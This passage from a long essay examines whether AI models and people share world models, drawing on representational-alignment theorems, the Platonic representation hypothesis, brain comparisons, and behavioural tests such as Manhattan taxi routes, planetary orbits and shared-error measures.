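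The corollary needs three assumptions. Both agents can bring their average regret as close to zero as we like. Both are *minimal*, which means that an agent's memory is the same after any two histories with the same profile. And whenever two histories have different profiles, the agents may face a bet whose clear answer is "yes" after one and "no" after the other. A bet that is clear after one history and close to a coin toss after the other isn't enough. Under these assumptions, the agents' memories M₁ and M₂ determine each other:

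M₁ = φ(M₂) and M₂ = ψ(M₁),

where φ and ψ are fixed rules of translation.

The reasoning resembles the proof that the smallest machine producing a given behaviour is unique. An agent that merged two histories with opposite answers would lose bets, and a minimal agent doesn't separate histories with the same answers. That leaves only one way to divide the histories, so both agents must use it.

Success explains only half of this result, because an agent can win its bets without being minimal. A driver who also remembers the colour of every front door can bet just as well. Translation is also a loose kind of match. Suppose the bets depend only on whether the bridge is open and whether the ring road is clear, which gives four profiles. One driver keeps a separate mark for each fact, and another remembers a single code number from 1 to 4. A list of four lines translates between them. But if the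 first driver forgets one mark, she still knows the other fact, while the second driver loses both if he forgets his number. The corollary counts their memories as the same, although they differ in much the same way as the composer's and the lister's.

### From the last layer to single units

Yamins and Nayebi prove a closer match for layered networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Two networks are *weakly* aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's sums into the other's without merging any. They are *strongly* aligned if each unit in one network corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale.

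Weak alignment normally allows units in one network to correspond to mixtures of units in the other. If one network has two units that compute x and y, and another has two that compute x + y and x − y, a linear map converts either pair into the other. But after the ReLU step, the first network's outputs bend where x or y is zero, while the second network's bend where x equals y or −y. No linear map can move a bend, so the two networks are no longer weakly aligned. If two networks are weakly aligned at both this layer and the next, their units must therefore already correspond one to one.

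The argument applies only to units whose bends affect the next layer. A ReLU unit is *used* if its summed input is above zero for some of the task's inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units the layer can have in any network of the same design that performs the task to a given standard. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them align. For a layer of 768 units and a task that requires 600, at least 78% align.

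A second theorem removes the need to check every pair of layers. It assumes that the layers are *minimal*, meaning roughly that each unit computes something distinguishable from what the others compute. This excludes redundant units, whereas the condition in Corollary 5 excluded redundant distinctions. If two such networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, the units of the layer before it must align, and so on back through the network. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". There are exceptions, but they would have probability zero if the weights were spread evenly over all possible settings. Training doesn't spread the weights evenly, and although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour the exceptions, they leave the question open.

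Real networks never match perfectly, so another version of the theorem allows a small mismatch e at the last layer. Each step back can multiply the mismatch by up to some factor L. In a layer of d units, k steps before the end, the share of units that align with an accuracy of at least θ is then at least

1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d),

if L is the same at every step. Take e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 768 and L = 2. Four steps back, at least 67% of the units align, but five steps back the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. I have invented these figures, and Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the factors for any real network.

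The chain also has to start with a match at the last layer. Two networks' last layers match automatically if their numerical outputs are exactly the same, but may not match if the networks only choose the same answers. Nielsen and colleagues found that even models with nearly identical output probabilities can have final embeddings that no linear map relates. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that performance on hard tasks forces single units to align, but their theorems support this only when something other than performance ensures that the last layers match.

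### Whether brains and large models meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi judge how close a network is to minimal by the share of a layer's units that the task requires, not by the number of weights, so a network with billions of weights can still be close to minimal. They expect this share to be moderate or high in real networks, because larger language models keep getting better at predicting text, which suggests that the added units are useful. This evidence is indirect, since a model could improve even if many of its units were idle. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the share by removing units or retraining with narrower layers. They also speculate that evolution favoured minimal networks in brains because these save energy.

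The theorems also assume that the layers of one system correspond to those of the other. Yamins and Nayebi extend the theorems to networks of different depths and to transformers, though in a transformer the units should align only inside each block. The stream of numbers that carries results between blocks has no preferred units, so a researcher who looked for matching units there could miss the ones inside the blocks. A brain and a transformer are much less alike than two transformers, and nobody has shown that their stages correspond closely enough for the theorems to apply.

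The two skull networks produce the same picture but differ in their early layers, so the theorems must not apply to them. This may be because drawing one picture is too easy a task, or because the networks had more units than they needed.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, tested more directly how similar function relates to similar representations. They used stitching, which joins the front of one network to the back of another through a simple connecting layer. If the combined network performs as well as the second network alone, the first network's representation contains everything the second needs for the task, in a form it can use. They stitched in both directions because one representation may contain everything in another but not the reverse. They also measured how well a connecting layer could reconstruct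 one network's representation from the other's.

Across 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers, highly similar representations almost always came with similar function, but layers that functioned similarly often had quite different representations. For instance, two networks can both recognise the dog in a photograph even if only one of them keeps the background colour. In terms of the earlier calculation, a was high but u was not low. The experiments covered only image models trained on labelled pictures and compared only networks of the same broad type.

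Almudévar and Ortega's theory nevertheless gives the contravariance principle some support. They prove that if two representations are equally informative for a detailed task, such as telling 100 kinds of object apart, they are also equally informative for any coarser version, such as sorting the same objects into 20 groups. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole input, and two representations that are equally good for that must contain the same information. A more detailed test therefore rules out more hidden differences between the systems that pass it, but few practical tasks are nearly as detailed as full reconstruction.

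### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The systems compared so far had the same task. A person and a language model learn from different inputs and for different purposes, so comparing them requires a broader claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows cast by the same world.

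"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks to develop similar representations. Training on more tasks and data leaves fewer representations that suit them all. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which limits the ways they can differ.

A mathematical argument covers an idealised case. Suppose that a network makes two observations a and b similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance:

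similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If snow and sledges occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, and different events never produced the same one, the probabilities would be the same for pictures, sentences and events. A network trained on either pictures or sentences would then learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

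Huh and colleagues compared models using nearest neighbours. They gave two models the same items and, for each item, listed the k items whose representations were closest to it in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other, while the weaker models varied more. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models.

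The highest score between the two media was 0.16. The score compares each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so on average fewer than two in ten matched, though chance would give about one in a hundred. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates a poor match or strong agreement obscured by noise.

### What converges, and how finely

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Measures that compare all the similarities among the items at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give higher scores to models with more dimensions, even if their representations are independent random numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance. In EPFL's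 *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić recalls that the team began by asking why a measure should find any similarity between two untrained, unrelated models.

They correct for this by shuffling the items, so that one model's response to a picture is paired with the other's response to an unrelated caption. They repeat the whole analysis many times with shuffled items, including the choice of the best layers. The level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero. If that level is 0.20, a raw score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

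After this correction, the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances. A correlation of 0.45 is still some trend in the overall arrangement, so their data weaken the original claim more than they refute it.

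*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every item with the least total length. Models also agreed increasingly on which links belong to this tree, so the convergence isn't only local. When the links' lengths had to match as well, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

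Their length test is severe, however. A link that both models share counts for

exp(−|ln D₁ − ln D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at the most tolerant setting (τ = 1), but for less than 0.0001 at the middle one (τ = 0.01). Two models could have quite similar distances and still score close to zero.

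A more serious doubt concerns the small number of items compared. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among as many as 15 million. The image model could then find cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make of car. The share of neighbours the two models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models still agreed as much when the collection grew, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between pictures and text also held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that the trend towards closer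 agreement levelled off in recent language models.

These results are compatible. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the standards of agreement by strictness. They note that the original hypothesis is that systems agree by the strictest standard, while the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest. Two drivers who agreed that the church, school and bakery are in the centre, and that the depot and mill are not, would do well on a coarse test of which places are neighbours, even if they disagreed about every street.

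Even a perfect match of this kind would be evidence only about world models in the structural sense. If two models agree about which pictures resemble each other, we still know little about what either predicts will happen next. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also objects that similar inner structures don't by themselves show that either model represents the world.

 The remedy that this 2026 paper suggests is to study what the models do with those structures in actual tasks.

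Convergence may be closer in narrower fields. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven leading models of the forces between atoms organise atomic surroundings in very similar ways, despite differences in design and data. The Decoder reports a related comparison in which scientific models with smaller errors had representations closer to the best model's. Physics gives such models a precise common target, which models of photographs and captions lack.

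### Comparisons with people

To compare a network with a brain, researchers give both the same pictures, sounds or sentences. They then use part of the data to fit each recorded brain response as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units, and test the fit on the rest. Yamins and Nayebi report that networks that do better at their own tasks usually predict brain responses better. Early, middle and late layers also tend to match early, middle and late areas of the brain's sensory pathways. Without being trained to, image networks develop units that respond to stripes at a particular angle, as many cells in the primary visual cortex do.

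These findings fit the contravariance principle, but the networks' design also contributes to the similarity, since untrained networks often predict brain responses better than chance. How similar two systems appear also depends on the measure. If a brain area has three copies of a unit where a network has one, a weighted sum can compensate, but a measure that compares all the similarities among the inputs may not. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study in which three common measures gave broadly similar rankings of models, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.73.

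*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions about language models from the Platonic hypothesis. Models should match brains better if they are larger, if they are trained on more kinds of task, and if they are trained on several media rather than text alone. Larger models usually also learn from more text, so confirming the first prediction wouldn't show whether size, success or data was responsible.

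The poor match that Xu and colleagues found on concepts' links with movement is also relevant here, although they compared answers and not inner activity. The mismatch would be surprising if success at language were enough to produce the whole human model, but we would expect it if a system can recover only the parts of the model that its training data carry information about.

Centaur links behaviour to inner activity more directly. It is a language model that was given extra training on people's choices, with no brain recordings. After this training, its inner states predicted human brain activity better than the original model's did. The two versions share the same design and earlier training, so the improvement must come from learning to predict choices.

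This doesn't show that Centaur models the experiments as people do. Brain activity during a decision partly reflects the choice the person is about to make, so any system that predicts choices better may also predict that activity better. Centaur also often succeeds without the task instructions, which suggests that it relies on regularities in how people choose rather than on an understanding of the task. The brain results make it less likely that Centaur resembles people only in its outputs, but a shared pattern of choosing would be enough to explain them.

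### Learning from the same source

Systems may also become alike because they learned from the same data. Language models train on overlapping text, and many image models train on similar photographs. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, an image model that learns from captions, matched language models better than other image models did. The match weakened after further training on image labels alone. They also cite Conwell and others, who found that training data had a large effect on how well networks matched brains.

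Shared data must mean more than training on the same files. Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched together networks trained on two different collections, one of objects and one of places, and a model trained only on text has seen no photographs. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and they sort both into the same categories. This could produce the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found, even if neither kind of model had captured much else about the world.

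The test items can also make two models' representations similar. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align. If half the test pictures show dogs and half show cars, almost any two competent models will separate them into the same two groups.

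To find out how much success contributes to internal similarity, researchers would have to vary success separately from the training data. They could compare equally successful models trained on unrelated data, and models that differ in success but were trained on the same data. The 78 image models don't allow a clean comparison because they differed in design, objective and data.

Two apprentices who learn from the map driver's trips and both work out his street plan do share a model, even though it came from a common source. But an observer who knows how they trained has a reason to expect this before seeing either of them drive. In the earlier calculation, shared training raises p, the probability of similar models before the test. It doesn't establish how often systems with different training would succeed with different models.

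Mistakes can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the map driver wrongly believes that Mill Lane is a dead end and never uses it. Apprentices who learn only from his trips will probably both leave it out of their plans, while a newcomer who explores the town will find that it leads to the river. If the apprentices agree with each other but not with the newcomer, they have converged on their teacher's model of the town. Language models learn from what people write, so when they agree with us on something true, they may have learned it from the world's regularities or from our account of them. When they agree with us on something that people commonly get wrong, that suggests they learned it from our account.

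## Which behavioural tests can tell similar models from different ones

A test is informative to the degree that systems with different models would answer it differently. Asking the apprentices and the newcomer each for the quickest way from the church to the river would immediately show that they disagree about Mill Lane, while counting their deliveries might never show it.

In Bayes' rule, such a test has a low u, the probability that systems with unlike models match. But a, the probability that systems with similar models match, also matters, because some tests are so hard that even a system with a good model may fail. Success on a hard test can be strong evidence of a model, while failure is weak evidence against one. Suppose an observer gives even odds that a driver has a street plan, and sends him across town in thick fog. If drivers with a plan arrive half the time and drivers without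 one arrive 5% of the time, his arrival raises the probability that he has a plan to 0.91, while his failure to arrive lowers it only to 0.34.

Engineers identifying an unknown system choose its inputs carefully, since some of its responses may never appear if they only watch. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, proposes studying people the same way. Experimenters would disturb a person's surroundings in controlled ways, for instance in virtual reality, and test a model of that person on disturbances not used to build it.

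Asking more questions of the same kind may not reveal that two models differ. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and did well on photographs like those in its training set. Photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler, and the network was using the ruler as a clue. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection might not have exposed this, but a few photographs of benign lesions next to rulers would have.

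### Legal turns and impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the models learned to predict the next direction. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

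All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the first model found the shortest route on 97% of new trips.

Making legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model, however. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A test needs longer sequences of moves to reveal that the program ignores the board.

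Vafa and colleagues therefore built two tests on the Myhill–Nerode idea. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination ahead, as it should. If two routes end in different situations, some continuations are legal after one but not the other, and the distinction test measures how many of these the model gets right. The researchers also introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving some way to reach the destination.

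| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

A perfect map would score 1 or 100% on every measure. Even the model trained on random walks fell short, so Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a map from its routes. They collected its routes for 6,400 pairs of places and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they took routes from the true map and inserted random mistakes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

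In a 2024 test, language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often allowed different continuations after two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

Someone who infers a shared world model from similar behaviour can accept all of this. A driver who goes wrong as soon as he is forced off his route does not behave like a driver with a perfect plan, and the two seemed alike only because the first tests were too narrow. The compression, distinction and detour tests also use only outputs, and they revealed differences that checking for legal turns had missed. The failures therefore count against narrow tests but show that behavioural testing can succeed. Detours, like street closures,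 also make it less plausible that a system is using a look-up table.

This reply is right, but it means the defender can no longer infer similar models from equal scores on an ordinary exam, because the taxi models had excellent scores too. He has to wait until the two systems also match under detours, new tasks and unusual questions. He also has to say in advance which of these matter, because otherwise no failure could count against his principle.

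### A good map and a lost driver

The failures don't prove that a model lacks a map, either. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a highly accurate map of Manhattan inside the same random-walk model.

The researchers first averaged the model's activity at each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, comparing new activity with these averages identified the taxi's position at least nine times in ten. To test whether the model used these patterns, they took a taxi one move from its destination, removed the pattern for its real position and added the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. A model that used the pattern should now choose the turn that leads to the destination from the new position. For 94% of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials. Simple read-outs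 of the activity also predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections not used to fit them.

The model made illegal turns because it sometimes confused one intersection with another. It stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its inner space, so the patterns overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to reconstruct the map. The control map had mistakes inserted at random, while the model confused particular intersections, which may be why the two maps looked so different.

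The compression test was misleading for a similar reason. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and in every pair the model's inner activity after both routes indicated the correct intersection. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the test, because the continuations later led into the long, distant rides that the model handles badly. The researchers partly fixed the problem by strengthening the correct position signal after every move, without changing the map. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on their run of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

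This model is like a driver who has an accurate street map but loses his place on it after a long detour. In the fog example, *a* was lower than anyone had assumed.

The detour test still separated the models that had a good map from those that didn't. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on varying traffic, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model by the same standard. When the team ran the detour test, the shortest-route and traffic models succeeded 0% and 0.2% of the time. A smaller random-walk model succeeded 78% of the time, more often than the large one, although its map was only about as good. Success on detours can therefore indicate that a model has a map, but it is a poor measure of how accurate the map is.

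### Learning a new task from a few examples

Another way to compare the drivers is to teach them something new, because what they infer from it depends on how they already organise the town. We can tell each driver which five houses flooded last winter and ask which others probably did. The map driver may notice that all five lie along the river and guess that other riverside houses flooded. The route driver has no map to show her this, so she may guess that the houses with similar routes flooded.

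Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a trained model has a particular world model. They give it many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state of the world, such as the position on a game board, and check how it extends what it learned from each task to new inputs. If it has the relevant world model, it should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state, and should often give different answers when the states differ.

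Their main case was the motion of planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for). The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the model further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

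In a larger experiment, they searched for a formula to summarise the model's force predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

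They also tried three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a small version of the task. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of its guesses for the rest were poor. These models had been trained on texts that explain Newton's law, so the test may have measured whether they would use the law without being told to, rather than whether they had learned it. The models also date from mid-2025, so the test is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

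The orbit model's failure doesn't show whether it had a different model of the planets rather than none. Kepler had a model of the solar system when he predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, long before Newton explained them by a force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated this with new networks. They traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small prediction errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions each network received, and tested whether linear probes could recover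 forces or the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity.

| Past positions the network can see | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network with a short view represented forces very precisely, as Newton's approach requires, while one with a long view represented ellipses, as Kepler's does. The network with the long view also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network that predicted better would therefore have missed the one that had found the deeper law, Newton's.

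An R² of 0.9 is still high, so the contrast is only a matter of degree, and a probe shows only that a quantity can be read from the network, not that the network uses it. A behavioural test could add evidence. Suppose a passing star suddenly changes a planet's speed. Newton's method needs only two positions after the disturbance to predict the new orbit, while an ellipse fitted to the last hundred positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that works like Newton's method would cope better with unfamiliar cases. On undisturbed orbits, both kinds of network predict well and would count as having a world model in the predictive sense.

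### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people also rely on assumptions about how someone who misunderstands a concept will answer. If a student can define a haiku correctly, a teacher can usually assume he would recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will define a haiku wrongly. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every common human misunderstanding, but they may not rule out a language model's. In that case, u is low for people but not for the model.

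Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. With the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed on 40% of requests to produce an example and 40% of requests to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

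It would be odd for a person to define these concepts and then fail the same tasks, but the study didn't measure how often this happens. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people wouldn't make such mistakes. Their argument is convincing for rhymes, but less so for the psychology questions, where the models had to find biases in posts from an online forum and match the judgements of behavioural scientists.

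The researchers also checked whether the models were consistent. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o's responses conflicted about 32% of the time, and o3-mini's less than 2%. In a second check, the models wrote new exam questions, answered them and marked the answers. The second check ranked the models very differently, with GPT-4o well ahead of o3-mini, so the two checks probably don't measure a single trait. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their error rates are not evidence about current models.

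Perfectly consistent answers from a system would show only that it has some stable model of a concept. In their work on theory of mind, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) test whether a language model has a coherent, abstract and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, even if that model doesn't resemble the human one. A system could answer every question about Sam and her popcorn consistently and still hold an account of belief that no person shares. To find out whether two systems share a model, we have to compare their answers with each other, including the wrong ones.

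### Making the same mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of shared mistakes called error consistency. It starts with the share of questions that two systems both get right or both get wrong, c_obs. Two accurate systems will often agree in this sense by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect if their errors were independent, c_exp:

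κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to both be right on 64 questions and both be wrong on 4, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.68. If they agree on 84 questions, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.5. If they fail on different questions, they agree on 60, and κ is −0.25.

*LAION-C* (2025) compared vision models with people on distorted images and found κ between 0.15 and 0.45, which it interprets as a large difference in behaviour. But people also make different mistakes from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group visual elements into wholes, the average κ between two people was 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A κ of 0.4 might be typical of two people on one task and unusually low on another, so a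 study that compares models with people also needs to measure κ between people on the same task.

The same study shows that the most accurate model need not be the most human-like. SigLIP, an image model trained on captions, was more accurate than people, but the correlation between its successes and the share of people who got each item right was 0.53. For Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in 2026, the correlation was 0.81. It tended to fail on the items that fewer people got right. This is better evidence that a model groups things in a similar way to people than a high score would be, but it comes from one kind of task.

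Error consistency ignores what the wrong answer was, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. The two children who calculated 52 − 38 as 26 and as 24 would count as agreeing, although their different answers reveal that they used different procedures. The measure also becomes unreliable as systems approach perfect scores. If two systems each get 99 of 100 questions right, chance agreement is 98%, and the result depends on whether both missed the same question. Researchers who compare strong models with experts need questions hard enough that both get many wrong.

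We can also check whether a mistake recurs across different kinds of question. If the map driver thinks that Mill Lane is a dead end, he should say so when asked, draw it that way on a sketch and avoid it when he drives. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, tested GPT-4o this way. It made the same mistakes when they changed the wording or language of a question, but its mistakes often changed when they asked for the same information in a substantially different way. They suggest that its answers may not come from a single world model.

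The first result counts against the idea that GPT-4o merely repeated stored phrases, since a stored English phrase wouldn't explain the same mistake in another language. The second result fits the driver with two overlapping atlas sheets, who might have Mill Lane wrong on only one. But it also fits a system with a single correct map that it sometimes fails to use, as the taxi model did. People aren't perfectly consistent either, so without giving them the same test, we can't conclude that GPT-4o is less unified than they are.

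### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often compare models with people by asking which model best predicts human answers. Few models match people well without adjustment, so they usually fit each model to the human data first. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this procedure can identify the right model when we know which one it is.

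They used a collection of millions of human judgements. In each trial, a person saw three pictures from a set of 1,854 and chose the odd one out. A vision model can make the same choice from the similarities S between its representations. The probability that picture a is the odd one out is

p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)],

so a is a likely choice when the other two, b and c, are similar. The number T controls how random the choices are. If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, a car has a similarity of 0 to both and T is 1, the model picks the car 79% of the time.

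Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to the human judgements. For each model, they found the linear transformation of its representations that best predicted people's choices, and set T so that the model's answers were as variable as people's. On the real data, several fitted models predicted people's choices about as well as the differences between people allowed, and no model was significantly better than all the others.

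They then used one of the fitted models in place of the people to generate artificial answers, and fitted all 20 original models to these answers from scratch. The model that had generated the answers should have predicted them best. It did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand trials, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The mistakes were systematic, since one model, a version of CLIP, predicted the answers best especially often when another model had generated them.

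More data didn't solve the problem because fitting changes the models. A linear transformation can stretch the features that matter to people and shrink the others, which moves all the models towards the same human-like arrangement. The models that changed most were often the hardest to identify afterwards. Limiting all the models to the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

Restricting the fitting, for instance by letting it stretch or shrink individual features but not mix them, made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human answers. Avitan and Golan call this a trade-off between predictive accuracy and identifiability. A model can do well on a flexible comparison if a suitable transformation can bring out the relevant information, while a strict comparison also requires that the information already be arranged as it is in people. Before looking at the scores,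 anyone asking whether two systems share a world model has to decide how much rearrangement to allow.

With real people, the problem is worse, because the human mind isn't among the 20 candidates. The best-fitting model may be only the most adaptable of a set of wrong ones. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing pictures for which the models' predictions differ, which would make each trial more informative. The result concerns one task and one set of models, but it is a reason for caution about studies that infer that a model has human-like representations because it predicts human choices.

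### Reading and altering inner states

If outputs leave the question open, we can look inside the system, at least when it is an artificial network. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of the board from the internal activity of their network, which had learned Othello from lists of moves. The probes worked even though the network had never seen a board. The researchers then altered the activity to change the colour of a disc in the position it represented, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The network was therefore using the information the probes had found, rather than just containing information from which an analyst could reconstruct the board.

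Vafa and colleagues cite a later analysis of an Othello network that found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, instead of a coherent model. In 2025, Quanta Magazine extended this claim to generative AI in general and said that some of the rules may contradict each other. The map in the taxi model is a counterexample to this broader claim.

A system can use local rules as the procedure for maintaining an inner board, which is its representation of the game. One rule might change a white disc to black if Black has just played on one side of it and already has a disc on the other. Enough rules of this kind, covering every square and direction, would keep the whole board up to date. The distinction between procedure and representation matters if some rules are missing or conflict, because the inner board will then be wrong in positions where those rules are needed.

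Vafa and colleagues found signs of such gaps. When they trained Othello networks further to report the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the board they reported often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The taxi model also gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell nearly all of its intersections apart. A model can therefore group states by the moves they allow and still have a detailed map.

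Evidence from inside a model can also overstate how good its map is. In the original taxi study, a probe read the current intersection correctly 91% of the time from the model trained on shortest routes. Using a different read-out, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections at least nine times in ten. A few detours were enough to show that something was wrong with this model, though an observer who saw only the 91% figure would have concluded that it had a good map.

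Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that we can't interpret inner states without behaviour. Suppose a probe separates sentences that a language model treats as true from those it treats as false. It might actually be tracking whether experts widely believe a sentence, since most true sentences in a test set are also widely believed. A probe can find only the categories that someone thought to look for. In work on Othello, researchers got very different results when they looked for "black" and "white" discs than when they looked for "mine" and "yours".

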